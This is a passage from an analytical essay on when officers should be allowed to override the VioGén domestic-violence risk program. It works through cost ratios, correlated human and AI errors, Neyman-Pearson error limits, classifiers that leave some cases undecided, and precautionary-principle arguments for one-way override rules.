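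Review time is also a cost of the one-way rule. Officers need to review only the cases that the program rates safe, but the example has 8,300 of them. The rule saves 1,180 units compared with the original program, so it reduces total cost only if each review costs less than about a seventh as much as a needless protection. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, make this cost central to their analysis, since an organisation that could add reviewers for free could eliminate its errors. A lower cut-off requires no extra reviews, but it requires more protection than the original program provides.

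A ministry can also adjust the cut-off and keep protective overrides. The best cut-off is then an estimated risk of 11.8%, well above the break-even probability, because the officer will catch some of the women below it. The total cost is about 3,690, slightly less than with either change alone. Sah and Stiglitz found a similar effect in organisations. Reviewers who can choose their own standards should be stricter in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy, partly because nobody in a polyarchy rechecks what they approve.

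### Other ways to use the officer's opinion

A protective override gives the officer's opinion full force in one direction and none in the other. It usually makes more sense to let the opinion count for as much as the officer's accuracy justifies. In the example, an "unsafe" rating from the officer multiplies the odds of an attack by 3.5, and a "safe" rating multiplies them by 0.375. If the program reports a calibrated probability, the ministry can combine it with the officer's rating as follows:

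- If the officer rates the case unsafe, protect the woman when the program's estimate is above 1.4%.
- If the officer rates the case safe, protect her when the program's estimate is above 11.8%.

With the same normal scores, this rule has a total cost of about 3,020, 19% less than either the original program with protective overrides or the retuned program alone. It allows overrides in both directions, but only near the break-even probability. The officer could remove protection from a woman whose estimated risk is 8%, but not from one whose risk is 30%. But the ministry needs calibrated probabilities and a good estimate of the officers' error rates to use this rule, and many agencies have neither.

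*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the work of Sah and Stiglitz, finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient structures for the organisations that use them.

A second officer can help when better probabilities are not available. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. On six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

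In the 10,000-case example with the original cut-off, this procedure costs 1,518 at 5 to 1, less than any of the four override rules. At 20 to 1 it costs 4,128, more than the protective-only rule, because the second officer can remove protection from women whom the program rated unsafe. The ministry could instead require a second officer only to confirm protective overrides. That would reduce the cost at 20 to 1 from 3,720 to 3,264 but add 1,760 reviews. Both results assume the second officer is as accurate as the first and errs independently of the first officer and the program.

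### Correlated errors

Assuming independence often overstates the value of the human check. VioGén's officers check a score based on their own answers, so if a woman does not mention a threat, both the program and the officer may miss the danger. The officer is then least likely to correct the score when a correction is most needed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first.

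The next table uses the original example at a ratio of 20 to 1 and adds a correlation between the program's and the officer's yes-or-no ratings. The correlation is measured separately among women in danger and among the others, and is set at the same value for both groups.

| Correlation | Additional attacks caught | Additional needless protections | Risk when only the officer rates the case unsafe | Total cost with protective overrides |
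|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1,620 | 8.0% | 3,720 |
| 0.25 | 94 | 1,350 | 6.5% | 4,367 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 1,080 | 4.3% | 5,013 |

The program alone costs 4,900, so the benefit of protective overrides disappears at a correlation of about 0.46. The officer still detects 70% of all women in danger, but at a correlation of 0.5, the officer detects only 24% of those the program missed. A ministry that measured the officers' accuracy on all cases would greatly overestimate what they add.

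Correlation between the officer's errors and the program's raises the cost of the rule among women in danger, because the officer is more likely to miss the same women as the program. It lowers the cost among women not in danger, because more of the officer's false alarms fall on women the program has already flagged. If the correlation were 0.5 among women not in danger and zero among women in danger, protective overrides would bring the cost down to 3,180. Agencies should therefore measure the two correlations separately.

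A study of repeated bowel cancer tests shows how much correlated errors can matter. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken the same stool test twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers and had a specificity of 90.1%. If the errors had been independent, a "believe the positive" rule would have raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered specificity to 81.1%. In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first and added 48 false positives, so sensitivity stayed at 90% and specificity fell to 86.4%.

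Ten cancers are too few to show that a repeat test never helps. An officer who has spoken to the victim may also know things that the form does not capture, so repeating the same test is close to the worst case for a second check. But the study shows that a second check can add false alarms without catching anything new.

Using a second AI as the checker raises the same problem. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no judgments from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. This is a correlation between the scores assumed to underlie the models' answers, so it is not directly comparable with the correlations in the table. When the same model judged a case several times, the median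 correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three such judgments was barely better than one.

Li and Hai also tested how much it helps to account for correlation when choosing how many approvals to require. Majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of approvals based on error costs, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and including correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the reduction therefore came from accounting for error costs, but the methods with and without correlations chose different numbers of approvals in about 41% of cases.

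### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation can also mislead the person who makes the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both have, and their errors are independent, two positive results mean an 83.1% chance. But if the AI has only repeated the doctor's reasoning from the same evidence, the chance is still 6.5%.

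People who overlook this shared evidence show what economists call correlation neglect. In the model of Amin and colleagues, its effect depends on the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The AI's advice always improves the person's estimates if that share is below one half, but above one half, advice from a weak AI makes them worse because double-counting does more harm than the new information does good. Under a protective-only rule, an officer could fail to raise the level because they read a low score as independent confirmation of a low-risk impression, when both came from the same answers on the form.

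Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and applied it to data from people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help. They did not ignore the overlap completely, and their larger mistake was to give the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But the estimated overlap was only 7% for one model and 13% for the other, so double-counting could not do much harm. Officers who fill in the program's own form probably share far more of its evidence.

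One remedy is to record the person's judgment before showing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours this order because it keeps the human judgment free of the AI's influence. A randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests how large that influence can be (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The judge disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail in 30.1% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in 24.5% when it was shown.

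Researchers can also use the hidden recommendations to count independent disagreements in each direction. In 195 of 943 cases, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it. In 89 cases the reverse happened. The two-condition test starts from these counts, but it also depends on what each person would have done without cash bail, which nobody can observe for those who had to post it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising whether judges see the recommendation still lets researchers measure the difference in error rates between judges with and without it. For decisions made by the algorithm alone, they can calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference.

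## What if the dangerous error must stay below a fixed limit?

The comparisons so far depend on a cost ratio, but a ministry may be unable to say how many needless protections are as bad as one missed attack. It can instead set a limit on the dangerous error, for example that police may miss at most 5% of the women who would be attacked, and choose the rule that meets this limit with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) writes the problem as minimising the false positive rate while keeping the false negative rate at or below a limit, α (alpha). Tian and Feng point out that this approach does not require anyone to specify costs. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) likewise aims to reduce false alarms in tumour images while capping the false negative rate.

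Limits of this kind provide the strongest argument for a one-way rule, because protective overrides cannot break them, however poor the officers' judgment.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The approach comes from the theory of hypothesis testing. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, without expecting a test to show whether any particular hypothesis was true. They could show mathematically how to control and minimise the two kinds of error, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner.

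Let x be everything the program knows about a case. Let d(x) be the probability of seeing x among women who would be attacked, and s(x) the probability of seeing it among women who would not. The lemma concerns the ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio. Among all rules that miss at most a share α of the women in danger, the one with the fewest false alarms is:

protect when d(x) / s(x) ≥ t

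where t is the value at which the rule misses exactly α.

To see why, suppose another rule also meets the limit. The women protected only under the lemma's rule include a share g of all women in danger. Their ratios are all at least t, so they include at most a share g/t of all women not in danger. The women protected only under the other rule must include at least a share g of all women in danger, or that rule would miss more than α. Their ratios are all below t, so they include at least a share g/t of all women not in danger. The other rule therefore raises at least as many false alarms.

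*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains t as a price. Extending protection to cases like x adds d(x) in detected danger and s(x) in false alarms, with false alarms weighted by t, so it is worthwhile when d(x) exceeds t × s(x). A ministry that sets a limit has therefore also chosen a cost ratio, even if nobody has calculated it. The next table shows this ratio for the program in the 10,000-case example, again assuming that the scores of women in danger and of other women follow normal distributions with the same variance.

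| Limit on missed attacks | False alarms | Implied cost ratio if 10% of women are in danger | Implied cost ratio if 1% are in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 14 to 1 | 158 to 1 |
| 5% | 32% | 31 to 1 | 342 to 1 |
| 1% | 58% | 132 to 1 | 1,452 to 1 |

The limit does not depend on the base rate, so the same 5% implies a far higher cost ratio for a rare harm than for a common one. A ministry could adopt a ratio of 342 to 1 by accident because 5% sounds reasonable, even if it would never defend that ratio openly.

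### How the umbrella algorithm sets the cut-off

In practice nobody knows d(x) and s(x), so designers have to choose a cut-off from past cases. A common method is to pick the cut-off that 5% of past harmful cases fall below. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Only about half the cut-offs kept the true error rate below 5%, because a cut-off fitted to one sample is about as likely to be too high as too low. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

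Their alternative is called an umbrella algorithm because it works with any program that produces scores. Applied to VioGén, it would have five steps:

1. Take the women in past data who suffered another attack and set half of them aside at random.
2. Train the program on the other half, together with the women who did not suffer another attack.
3. Score the held-out women and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
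4. For each score in the list, calculate the probability that a cut-off there would miss more than α of all women in danger.
5. Choose the highest cut-off for which this probability is at most δ (delta), the risk of failure that the ministry will accept.

The fourth step needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Suppose there are n held-out women and the cut-off is the j-th lowest score. Let q be the score below which exactly α of all women in danger fall. The cut-off misses too many women only if it lies above q, and that happens only if fewer than j of the held-out women scored below q. Each of them does so with probability α, independently of the others, so the probability of breaking the limit is at most

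the sum, for i from 0 to j − 1, of C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i women out of n.

The most cautious cut-off available is the lowest score in the list. It breaks the limit only if none of the held-out women scored below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. With α and δ both at 5%, an agency needs at least 59 held-out women, because 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%. With fewer, the algorithm cannot give this guarantee at any cut-off. The other half of the harmful cases go into training, so the agency needs about 118 in total.

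Small samples also cause more false alarms. With 59 held-out women, the cut-off misses one woman in 60 on average, well below the 5% limit. At that miss rate, the program in the table would flag about half of the women who are not in danger. With 500, the cut-off rises to the 17th lowest score and the average miss rate rises to 3.4%. The program would then flag 38% of the women who are not in danger. A ministry would have to know the distributions exactly to reduce this to 32%.

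There may be too few cases of a rare harm to support a strict limit. Tong and colleagues applied the algorithm to 6,365 observations from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of the observations preceded a state-led mass killing. With 30 of those held out, the strictest limit possible at a δ of 5% is 9.5%. With a δ of 10%, they suggested a limit of 20% for analysts who wanted to flag no more than 40% of the harmless cases. If one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting violence, as the head of VioGén estimated, then holding out 59 killings would require data on about 590,000 women, and training the program would require more.

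### Why protective overrides preserve the limit

Suppose the program meets the limit and officers then review its ratings under a one-way rule. A woman in danger goes without protection only if the program rated her safe and no officer raised her level. The women missed after the review are therefore all women whom the program had already missed:

P(program safe and not raised | danger) ≤ P(program safe | danger) ≤ α

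The first inequality always holds. The umbrella algorithm ensures that the second holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The final decisions therefore have the same guarantee as the program, with the same α and δ.

The proof assumes nothing about the officers, who may be careless or prejudiced, or make the same mistakes as the program. The two-condition test requires data on officers, but keeping the dangerous error below a fixed limit under a one-way rule does not. This matters most when a system is new and nobody has yet measured how good the human checks are.

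The guarantee holds even if the officer raises cases at random. If the officer raises one in five of the women whom the program rated safe, misses in the 10,000-case example fall from 20% to 16%, which is still within a 20% limit, but false alarms rise from 10% to 28%. Lowering the program's cut-off until it also produced 28% false alarms would have cut misses to about 6%.

Relaxing overrides can break the limit. If the program misses a share m of the women in danger and officers remove protection from a share w of those it caught, the miss rate rises to m + (1 − m) × w. If the program is already exactly at the limit, a single mistaken removal pushes the miss rate over it. In the example, allowing only relaxing overrides raises misses from 20% to 44%. A two-way rule raises them to 30%, the officer's own miss rate.

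A ministry could still allow relaxing overrides under a fixed limit, but it would have to measure the officers' miss rate first. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* shows that when a case counts as positive only if both tests are positive, the miss rate cannot exceed the sum of the two tests' miss rates. In the example, that sum is 50%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% using this bound, the program's and the officers' miss rates would have to add up to no more than 5%, a demanding standard for people making hard judgments quickly.

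The proof is about ratings, though, and rating fewer women too low may not reduce attacks. Because patrols are limited, raising some women's ratings could draw patrols away from others and increase attacks on them, even though no one's rating was lowered.

Researchers face a similar problem in conformal risk control, a family of methods that adjust how cautious a system is until its expected loss falls within a limit. The standard method assumes that more caution never increases the loss, so it can move from bold settings to cautious ones and stop at the first that meets the limit, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the standard method's guarantee may fail when caution reduces some errors and increases others, as can happen in medical screening with several diagnostic criteria. It proves a weaker guarantee for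 such cases, in which the loss may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the calibration data grow.

### What the limit does not guarantee

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A program that rates every woman unsafe meets any limit on misses, and so do officers who raise the rating in every case. The lemma gives the rule with the fewest false alarms only when the two distributions are known. Tong and colleagues state that, without assumptions about the data, they cannot show that their algorithm comes close to that minimum.

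In the 10,000-case example, protective overrides reduce misses from 20% to 6% but raise false alarms from 10% to 28%. Lowering the program's cut-off until the program alone misses 6% gives about 28.5% false alarms. That is 44 more women protected needlessly than with overrides, out of the 9,000 who are not in danger. This estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. If the standard deviation is 25% larger among women in danger than among the others, lowering the cut-off gives 35% false alarms. If it is 20% smaller, the rate is 24%.

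With enough past cases, the umbrella algorithm can guarantee that the retuned program's miss rate stays within 6%. Under the one-way rule, the ministry can be sure only of the program's own miss rate of about 20%, and reaching 6% depends on officers catching 70% of the women the program missed. If the officers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the program's, misses fall only to 15% and false alarms rise to 22%. A retuned program could reach the same 15% miss rate with about 14% false alarms.

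Dependence can also help. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two coronavirus tests, an antibody test and a PCR test, which detects the virus itself. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the infection may have cleared and the PCR test is likely to be negative, so each test can find people the other misses. Similarly, officers who were especially good at spotting dangers not on the form could bring misses below 6%.

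The guarantee applies to future cases only if women in danger continue to resemble those in the held-out sample. A change in the base rate does not affect the guarantee, because the algorithm sets the cut-off using harmful cases alone. But if more men begin to threaten their partners in ways that the form does not record, more women in danger will receive low scores and the program's miss rate may exceed α. Protective overrides still cannot raise that rate.

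*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for populations in which both the harmful and the harmless cases have changed. It uses data from the old population where they are informative and keeps them from distorting the result where they are not. Earlier methods allowed for changes only in the group whose error they minimise, not in the group whose error they cap.

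Police data record an attack only if protection failed to prevent it. If protection works better at higher levels, women with low scores will be over-represented among the recorded attacks. The algorithm will then set a lower cut-off than the limit requires, which causes extra false alarms but doesn't break the limit.

The guarantee also fails if designers loosen the program's cut-off because they expect people to catch its mistakes. In the example, the cheapest cut-off to combine with protective overrides was an estimated risk of 11.8%. At that cut-off the program misses 16.5% of women in danger, and the officers reduce this to about 5%. If the officers stop raising levels, misses return to 16.5%. A ministry that wants to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% must therefore require the program to meet that limit before any human review.

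### Limiting both errors by leaving cases undecided

When the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap heavily, no single threshold can keep both errors low. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) proposes a method that limits both errors by using two thresholds and leaving the uncertain cases between them undecided. If VioGén used this method, it would rate women who score below the lower threshold as safe and women who score above the upper one as unsafe, and would leave the rest for further assessment.

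The method limits what Rava and Gang call selective errors, which are measured only among women who received a decision. Of these women, the selective miss rate is the share of those in danger who were rated safe, and the selective false-alarm rate is the share of those not in danger who were rated in danger. The aim is to leave as few cases undecided as possible while keeping both rates within their limits.

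The program first learns its scores from one set of cases. The algorithm then tests every possible pair of thresholds on a separate calibration set. For each pair, it counts decisions and errors among the harmful cases and among the harmless ones. A pair passes if the counts in both groups give strong enough evidence that the true error rates are below their limits. Testing thousands of pairs would normally let some bad ones pass by chance. Rava and Gang calculate the pass mark from the probability that any pair whose true error rate exceeds a limit would pass, so the number of pairs does not weaken the guarantee. The algorithm then combines the passing pairs by taking the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper one. If no pair passes, it leaves every case undecided.

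With probability at least 1 − δ, both selective error rates are within their limits. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the scores are, and even if the base rate changes, but not if what harmful or harmless cases look like changes. Limiting both errors takes more data than limiting one. With both limits and δ at 5%, the calibration set needs at least 72 harmful and 72 harmless cases, compared with 59 harmful cases for the umbrella algorithm.

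Rava and Gang tested the method on 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. Within two years, 2,809 had a recorded new offence. A simple model predicted reoffending from age, prior offences and the COMPAS score. Each of 1,000 random splits of the data used 500 people for training, 4,000 for calibration and 1,672 for testing. The same limit applied to wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend and to wrongly predicting that they would not.

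| Limit on each error | Average share of people left undecided |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 35.5% |

At the 25% limit, both error rates on the test data were below 25% in at least 95% of the splits, but about 1,070 of the 1,672 people got no prediction. At the 20% limit, the method left every case undecided in 570 of the 1,000 splits. The umbrella algorithm, which decides every case, kept the first error below 25% but left the second well above it. A model that predicted defaults among 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan gave similar results, with 87.6% undecided at a 15% limit and 13.5% at a 30% limit.

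Some of this indecision comes from the overlap between the two groups, which more calibration data cannot remove. The rest comes from requiring certainty with a limited sample. In simulations with normally distributed scores, where the groups were two standard deviations apart, about as far as in the 10,000-case example, the method left 42.2% of cases undecided at error limits of 10%. A rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4% undecided.

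Someone still has to decide the remaining cases, and the two limits do not cover those decisions. Suppose the ministry in the 10,000-case example knew the distributions and set both limits at 10%. The program would leave the cases of about 1,380 women undecided, and 138 of these women would be in danger. If police protected all 1,380, the result would be the same as using the lower threshold alone, and the overall false-alarm rate would be 22%. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical rule called "believe the extreme", under which only patients with an indeterminate first result take a second test. If officers' judgment served as the second test for the undecided women, with the accuracy assumed earlier and independent errors, 12.8% of all women in danger would go without protection and 11.4% of the others would receive it needlessly, both above the 10% limits.

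Even so, at a cost ratio of 20 to 1, this arrangement has a total cost of about 3,580, compared with 3,720 for the one-way rule (the original program with protective overrides), and officers review 1,380 cases instead of 8,300. The officers' opinions count in both directions, but only where the program is unsure. Also letting officers raise the ratings of women the program had rated safe would preserve the limit on selective misses, by the same proof as before, but not the limit on false alarms.

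## Does the precautionary principle support a one-way rule?

The calculations so far depend on information about the harm from errors, officers' skill or past cases, which a ministry may not have. People who defend cautious rules without such data often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." for putting off cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

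The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Supporters of the precautionary principle intend it mainly for uncertainty and ignorance. They disagree about what it requires, and three versions matter for override rules.

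### Three versions of the principle

The Rio version says only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In police protection, this means a ministry should not stop officers from raising a woman's level just because they cannot prove she is in danger. That supports protective overrides, but it does not show that overrides that reduce protection should be forbidden.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such weak versions truisms, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. Nearly one in five Americans took that position in a poll, agreeing that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the weak version also rules out decision methods that lead to inaction when probabilities are missing, as cost-benefit analysis can.

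A second version places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky option. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists adopted it at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The proponent has to show safety to some set standard, which can be lower than certainty, and the dispute is then about how high to set it.

For overrides, the risky option is lowering a level. Suppose again that wrongly lowering a woman's level is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, so lowering it is justified only if her risk is below 4.8%. Suppose also that the ministry knows only that her risk lies between 10% and 30%. If it is 10%, an officer can justify lowering her level with evidence that is at least 2.2 times as likely to appear when a woman is safe as when she is in danger. If it is 30%, the evidence must be at least 8.6 times as likely. A precautionary ministry would require the stronger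 evidence, but an officer who had it could still lower the level.

A burden of proof also affects what people try to find out. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show the product is safe, but a reason to avoid studying it if it may sell until somebody proves harm. Similarly, officers have a reason to check whether the man has moved away if they may lower a level when they can document why, but under an absolute ban on lowering levels, that check cannot change the level.

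Under the third version, which decision theorists call maximin, decision-makers choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This version comes closest to supporting an absolute ban, because the worst result of lowering a level is a killing, while the worst result of keeping it is usually needless protection.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin is too cautious to use as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 using maximin only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls.

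Gardiner's first condition is that nobody can estimate the probabilities confidently. A new program meets this condition for a while. VioGén's own scores no longer meet it, since police have used the system for millions of assessments. But officers may not lower its risk levels, so the ministry has no record of how well they would judge when to lower them.

The decision-makers must also care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Under a one-way rule, they give up the benefits of overrides that correctly relax a decision, such as freeing patrols and ending surveillance of harmless men. These benefits are small if protection is a monthly phone call, but large if another woman needs the patrol or if the cautious decision is to keep someone in jail.

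Third, the options that maximin rules out must have unacceptable outcomes, and a killing is clearly unacceptable. But the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel restates this part of Gardiner's proposal as a requirement that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe, and police protection is not sure to prevent a killing.

Finally, the bad outcome must be realistic. Hopster notes that scholars of the principle seem to agree on this point, despite their other disagreements. An attack after police lower a level is realistic in most cases, but hardly so while the man is in prison in another country. A ban without exceptions applies in both situations.

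A one-way rule can meet all four conditions, but only in a narrow set of cases. For example, a new hospital program might hold back prescriptions it flags as possibly lethal until a pharmacist has phoned the doctor. If the patients can safely wait an hour, forbidding staff to release the drugs before that call does little harm.

Maximin also gives no reason to trust a program more than an officer. If a woman is rated low risk, the worst case is that she is killed, whether the program or an officer chose the rating. A ministry that applied maximin to each woman separately would give everyone the highest rating, so officers would have no ratings left to raise.

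### Choosing a rule when the officers' skill is unknown

The ministry could instead apply maximin to the choice between override rules. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 women and a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the ministry has no idea how good its officers are. They might be excellent (right about 95% of women in each group), weaker (70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as before), or no better than a coin toss. The table gives the total cost of each rule, in units of one needless protection.

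| Rule | Excellent officers | Weaker officers | Officers who guess | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 3,450 |
| Protective overrides only | 1,505 | 3,720 | 6,950 | 6,950 | 2,050 |
| Relaxing overrides only | 4,845 | 8,980 | 12,450 | 12,450 | 7,550 |
| Two-way rule | 1,450 | 7,800 | 14,500 | 14,500 | 9,600 |

Maximin selects the rule with the lowest figure in the "highest cost" column, which is the rule that allows no overrides. Officers who guess would raise the levels of thousands of women who are not in danger, and a ministry can avoid that by not letting officers override.

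The last column uses a different criterion, minimax regret. Regret is how much more a rule costs than the best rule for officers of that skill. Minimax regret selects the protective-only rule, whose regret is never more than 2,050. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke consider minimax regret the better interpretation of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Maximin also requires only a ranking of outcomes, while minimax regret requires numerical values.

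If the ministry can rule out officers who merely guess, both methods select only protective overrides. The precautionary case for a one-way rule can therefore depend on which scenarios the ministry accepts as realistic. A small trial of the officers' judgment might settle that better than further argument about principles.

### Is maximin needed at all?

Steel doubts that Gardiner's conditions help with hard cases, because when the conditions hold, the decision is easy and many other rules recommend the same thing. For example, a ministry that knew nothing about a woman could treat an attack and no attack as equally likely. It would then protect her at any cost ratio above 1 to 1, without using maximin. The philosopher Greg Bognar concludes from such agreement that maximin is redundant. The usual reply is that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance creates a false sense of precision.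 *There is no core to precaution* goes further than Steel and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a less extreme alternative that gives bad outcomes extra weight but still counts the others. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. If leaving a woman unprotected has a 90% chance of ending well, that outcome gets a weight of 81% and an attack gets 19%. If wrongly ending protection is 20 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, this method lowers the break-even probability of an attack from 4.8% to about 2.5%. An officer with good evidence that the risk is 1% could still end the protection.

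Whether the ministry should be this cautious depends partly on who faces the gamble. Buchak notes that attitudes to risk matter less when people repeat a gamble many times, because the results average out. For a ministry that handles hundreds of thousands of cases, this favours weighing outcomes by their probability, without extra caution. But each woman faces the gamble once. Buchak also argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume those others are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. This supports the lower threshold for the woman, but its overall implication is less clear because the decision also affects the man under surveillance, who most wants to avoid a different outcome.

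### Keeping the chance to learn

Another argument for caution applies even to people who are not especially averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in the same year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that an authority could preserve or open to logging. The authority can preserve the forest now and log it later, but it cannot log the forest now and preserve it later. If it expects to learn more about the forest's worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, called option value or quasi-option value. Fisher later listed three conditions for this benefit: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect that the uncertainty will shrink over time, and at least one irreversible option.

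Lowering a woman's level is like logging, since police can restore protection later but cannot undo an attack. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the man is dangerous, in which case he will attack as soon as protection ends. An attack counts as a loss of 20. Protection always works, and each month of it counts as a loss of 1, whether or not she needs it. The police are planning two months ahead, and an expert assessment at the end of the first month will show whether he is dangerous.

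| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| End protection now | 20 × 0.08 = 1.60 |
| Protect her for both months | 2.00 |
| Protect her for one month, then follow the assessment | 1 + 0.08 × 1 = 1.08 |

Without the assessment, the police should end protection now, because doing so has an expected loss of 1.60, compared with 2.00 for starting with protection. The chance to learn from the assessment reduces the expected loss of starting with protection to 1.08, so the police should wait for it. The option value is the difference between 2.00 and 1.08, or 0.92. With the assessment available, waiting has the lowest expected loss whenever the man's chance of being dangerous is above 5.3%, so the police don't need to know whether it is 6% or 12%.

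The argument fails if waiting yields no information. If the expert never reports, police who wait have paid for a month of protection and still face the same decision, so ending protection at once is cheaper. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth is above 43%.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the authority decides. That assumption fits an expert assessment but not watching whether the man attacks, because protection may itself prevent the attack.

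The argument can also fail when the cautious decision is irreversible. Suppose a harmless man loses his job because of a month of surveillance, and the ministry considers this as bad as another month of needless protection. The cost of waiting then rises from 1.08 to 2.00, and ending protection again has the lower cost. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when a government pays for equipment that has only one use. In Sunstein's view, any option may cause irreversible losses. He adds that every decision is irreversible in some sense, since nobody gets the time back, so what matters is how serious the lasting loss is.

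Even where option value applies, it justifies caution only while there is something to learn. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the principle as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. Regulators similarly use precautionary defaults, which are cautious assumptions they keep until they have better data. For instance, toxicologists usually set a dose for humans by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, without claiming that humans are a hundred times as sensitive.

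VioGén's rule is partly temporary in this sense, because regular reassessments can lower the risk level. But however long police wait, what an officer knows can lower the level only if it changes an answer on the form.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

Sunstein mainly criticizes strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even when a risk to health or safety is merely possible. He argues that they forbid every course of action, because every option carries risks. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but denies them useful ones. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. Strict arsenic limits may raise the price of public water so much that people switch to private wells, which can contain more arsenic.

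Police protection has the same problem when patrols are scarce. A rule against any decision that might lead to a woman being killed would forbid police both from moving a patrol from one woman to another and from leaving it where it is.

The ministry could reply that the override rule concerns only the woman whose case the officer is assessing. Steel rejects a similar defence by the philosopher Per Sandin, who says that giving antibiotics before surgery is precautionary with respect to infection and that resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm of the action under discussion. He also thinks that requiring a minimum level of evidence is not enough, since harms from the precaution may reach that level too.

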